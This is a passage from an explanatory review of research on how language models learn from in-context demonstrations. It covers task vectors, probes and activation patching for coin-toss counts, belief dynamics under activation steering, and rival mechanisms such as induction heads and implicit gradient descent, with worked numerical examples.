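| Upper case to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Both directions mixed | 100% | 55% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

On the mixed task, the vector could lead the model to the right letter but not reliably to the right case. Antonyms are the "exact opposites" exception, which may be why the vector still works on them. I think the theory is one explanation among several, because the extraction method could also have caused the failure. If the prompt ends with a lower-case dummy query, the model's representation at the last arrow may already encode "make this upper case", although the demonstrations show a swap.

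The vector also depends on order. Dong and colleagues altered one demonstration at a time and found that altering later ones changed the vector more, whereas an exact summary of independent examples would weight them all equally. Their theory predicts the stronger effect of later demonstrations for a network with a causal mask if random disturbances during training lead it to keep spare copies of the evidence.

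How well a task vector reproduces the effect of demonstrations also depends on which demonstrations it is extracted from. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, extracted vectors from 20 random sets of 30 demonstrations. For each set, they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the demonstrations and its predictions with the vector. The divergence varied from set to set, and a smaller divergence generally went with higher accuracy, with most correlations stronger than 0.6. They then made the inserted vector depend on the query, using a matrix fitted by regression to convert the query's hidden state into the change that the demonstrations would have made. This raised average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier methods on eight classification datasets.

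Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, explain why one fixed vector falls short. An attention head's output is a weighted average, so it splits exactly into two parts:

output = w × (output if the demonstrations were hidden) + b

Here w is the share of a head's attention that goes to tokens outside the demonstrations, and b is what the head retrieves from the demonstrations. If a head gives the demonstrations 40% of its attention, w is 0.6. Adding a fixed vector supplies something like b but omits the scaling by w.

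The evidence for task inference is that w and b stay fairly constant across queries for the same task. If a head mainly retrieved the demonstration most like the query, b would change with the query. The formula alone isn't evidence, because it holds for any head and any prompt. Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over a number of queries, then applied them to new queries without demonstrations. Over eight tasks, three of them reasoning tests, this did better overall than the fixed vectors they compared it with. Only a few combinations of layer and token position mattered much, and these differed between tasks, so the representation of the task, if there is one, is probably spread over several places.

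Training doesn't seem to require a model to form a clean representation of the task. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic tasks form task vectors on their own, but that these vectors are noisy. The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss to strengthen the vectors and confine them to one place in the model.

### Counting coin tosses

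For a coin with a fixed bias, the agreed summary is the number of tosses and the number of heads. In their study measuring the penalty from order effects, Chlon and colleagues trained linear probes to read these two counts from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The probes were almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9998 (1 would be exact).

A probe for the share of heads did less well, at 0.90 for Qwen and 0.78 for Llama. The two results are compatible because dividing one count by another is not a linear operation, and small errors matter more in short sequences. If the lengths run evenly from 1 to 100, an R² of 0.9998 still allows a typical error of about 0.4 in a count, which changes the share by about 0.4 percentage points after 100 tosses and 10 percentage points after four.

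To find out whether Qwen uses the counts, they paired prompts with different counts and transplanted activations from one (the "clean" prompt) into the other (the "corrupt" one). They scored the result as

restoration = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

where each term is the gap between the model's scores for the two candidate answers. If the gap is 2 in the clean prompt, −1 in the corrupt one and 1.6 after the transplant, restoration is 2.6/3, or 0.87. They transplanted either the whole hidden state or only four directions within it, which they had fitted on separate prompts:

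| Task | Layer | Whole state | Four fitted directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 24 | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.05 |
| Coin | 26 | 0.93 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Key-binding | 24 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Key-binding | 26 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

On the coin task, four directions out of thousands carry nearly all the information that matters, and the random controls show that an arbitrary disturbance of the same size does not have the same effect. Key-binding requires the model to know which value goes with which key. A few directions are poorly suited to storing a list of arbitrary pairs, so the lower figures for key-binding make sense. Few-shot tasks probably range between these two extremes.

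However, layer 24 is near the end of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, so the transplanted state could represent "heads is likely next" and not the counts behind that prediction. More tosses would help distinguish these possibilities. With a uniform prior, three heads in four tosses and 75 in 100 give similar predictions, 0.67 and 0.75, but one more head should raise the first by 5 percentage points and the second by only a quarter of a point. A transplant that reproduced this difference would be much stronger evidence that the model is using counts.

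### Forcing a network to summarize

In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) built a two-part network that had to infer the task. One part compresses the examples into a short vector, and the other predicts the answer from that vector and the query. They compared it with an ordinary transformer of the same size, in which the query can attend to the examples directly, and trained both from scratch on regression, classification and several reasoning problems.

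The two-part network did not cope better with unfamiliar data than the ordinary one, though the researchers had expected it to because it couldn't rely on shortcuts such as finding the nearest example. On regression with queries spread three times as widely as in training, both networks got much worse, and the ordinary one held up slightly better. On classification and on new combinations of familiar rules, both did fairly well.

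In most of the tasks, a linear probe could recover the true latent variable from the short vector, so the vector wasn't the problem. When Mittal and colleagues replaced the second part of the network with the correct formula (for linear regression, multiplying the inferred weights by the query's input), performance on unfamiliar data improved greatly. The main exception was non-linear regression, where the latent variable was probably too hard to infer. So the network had usually inferred the task but had learned to apply it only to queries like those in training.

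This counts against the idea that finding the right task is enough for good generalization, but not against the posterior predictive, which also depends on the probability of each answer given the task. These networks got that probability wrong. Ordinary transformers may still infer tasks. Mittal and colleagues could alter the short vector and get the predictions that fit a different task, and they found nothing in the ordinary transformer that worked this way. But their search could have missed the information if the network spreads it across many layers and positions. They also used small networks trained on one type of problem at a time, with no causal mask, so the results may not carry over to language models.

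### Sudden changes of mind

If a model is weighing hypotheses, its behaviour should change quickly when one becomes more probable than another. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave GPT-3.5 models coin tosses that followed a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. GPT-3.5 switched sharply from calling the sequence "random" to calling it "non-random" as the pattern went on. When asked to continue the sequence, it first produced random-looking tosses and later repeated the pattern.

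Bigelow and colleagues take the sharpness as a sign of *model selection*, in which the model uses only the likeliest hypothesis, rather than the averaging in the posterior predictive. But averaging can be quick too. Suppose a particular pattern starts with odds of 1 to 1,024 against a fair coin. Each toss that fits doubles the odds, because the pattern gives it a probability of 1 and the coin gives it 1/2:

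| Tosses seen | Probability of the pattern | Next toss fits: averaging | Next toss fits: selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Averaging also produces an S-shaped curve, with most of the change in about six tosses, so the shape alone can't separate the two explanations. One would have to check whether the odds double with each toss or jump all at once. The result is still evidence against accounts in which errors shrink smoothly as examples accumulate.

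A later study connects such curves with the inside of the network. *Activation steering* means adding a chosen direction to a model's hidden states to push its behaviour one way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the push as a change in the prior and the demonstrations as evidence:

log odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

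Here b is the log odds before any push or evidence, m is the strength of the push, N is the number of demonstrations, and the other symbols are fitted constants. With made-up values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 36 demonstrations to reach even odds without a push. A push of 2 nats in favour of the behaviour reduces this to 16, and an equal push against it raises it to 64.

They tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 demonstrations of a persona, such as a narcissist answering yes or no to statements about themselves. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting, and at 0.97 with the switching points. Half the statements called for "yes", so steering wasn't just making "yes" more likely.

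This is the most direct link so far between an internal state and something like log odds, but strong steering broke the pattern. Steering also usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. Calling steering a change in the prior is partly a choice of words, since a fixed amount of extra evidence would enter the formula in the same way.

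The exponent is a bigger departure from the simple account. For equally informative, independent examples, α should be zero. With α = 0.5, the first demonstration adds 1 nat and the 36th adds 0.08. Si and colleagues' experiments with ambiguous labels also supported this. The formula includes only the number of demonstrations and describes average behaviour, so it can't predict the effect of choosing different demonstrations or reordering them.

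### Other ways to learn from examples

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that don't involve a latent task. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. A softer version averages the demonstrations' outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the query's. In a third proposal, the network's layers use gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, to fit a small internal model to the demonstrations.

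Literal copying can't fully explain few-shot performance. After "France: Paris" and "Turkey: Ankara", a model that only copied could answer "Paris" or "Ankara" for Australia, but never "Canberra". Averaging the demonstrations' outputs has the same limitation unless the model averages something more abstract than words. Both mechanisms suit classification better, because the right label is usually already in the prompt. Xiong and colleagues cite a finding by Yin and Steinhardt that function-vector heads contribute more to few-shot performance than induction heads do. The two types may overlap. Todd and colleagues found that the function-vector heads they identified attend mostly to the demonstrations' outputs, as induction heads would, but that not all of them match repeated tokens in other text.

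These mechanisms can also give exactly the Bayesian answer. For example, if inputs 1 and 2 have outputs 2 and 3 and the noise variance is 1, ridge regression, which is Bayesian under a bell-curve prior, gives a weight of (1×2 + 2×3)/(1² + 2² + 1), or 1.33. For a query of 3, it predicts 4. The same prediction can be calculated without representing the task, as 0.5×2 + 1×3, a sum of the two outputs weighted by comparing the query with each input. Gradient descent with a penalty on large weights also reaches 1.33 if it runs for enough steps. Even copying is Bayesian for a learner who believes that each input has its own unrelated output, because only earlier cases of the same input are relevant.

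The mechanisms differ in what they predict about the prompt:

| Mechanism | Most useful demonstrations | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a task | Those that rule out rival tasks | None, if the examples are independent |
| Copying | Those with the same input as the query | None, unless recent matches count for more |
| Similarity-weighted average | Those with inputs like the query's | None, unless position affects the weights |
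| Gradient descent on all examples together | Those that pin down the internal model | None |
| Gradient descent on one example at a time | Much the same, but recent ones count for more | Later examples have more influence |

To see the difference in the last two rows, suppose the input is always 1 and the internal weight starts at 0. If the network moves the weight halfway towards each output in turn, the weight ends at 0.5 after outputs of 2 then 0, but at 1 after 0 then 2. Chung and colleagues expect the order of worked solutions to matter for a similar reason, because it changes the intermediate states the model passes through.

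Like the Bayesian account, most of its rivals ignore order in their basic form, so we can't use order effects to decide which is right. Real networks may also be more complicated than any of these accounts describes. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the heads that read the demonstrations favour later ones, with a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 nats between the first position and the last. Another 24 heads counteract this, and when the researchers disable them, the model is biased towards whichever label came last. The model is therefore neutral on average because two opposing biases offset each other, but they need not cancel on any particular prompt.

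The choice of demonstrations is better evidence of whether a model infers the task. For the query "Australia", the pair "Papua New Guinea: Port Moresby" is geographically close but ambiguous, because Port Moresby is both the capital and the largest city. The pair "Turkey: Ankara" is more distant but unambiguous, because Turkey's largest city is Istanbul. The Turkey pair should raise the probability of "Canberra" more if the model infers a task, and the Papua New Guinea pair should raise it more if the model relies on similarity. Earlier results are mixed, since ambiguous verbs did little harm in past-tense prompts but using the most similar questions as demonstrations greatly improved GPT-3's factual answers. A model could easily do both, using some heads to identify the task and others to look up relevant examples.
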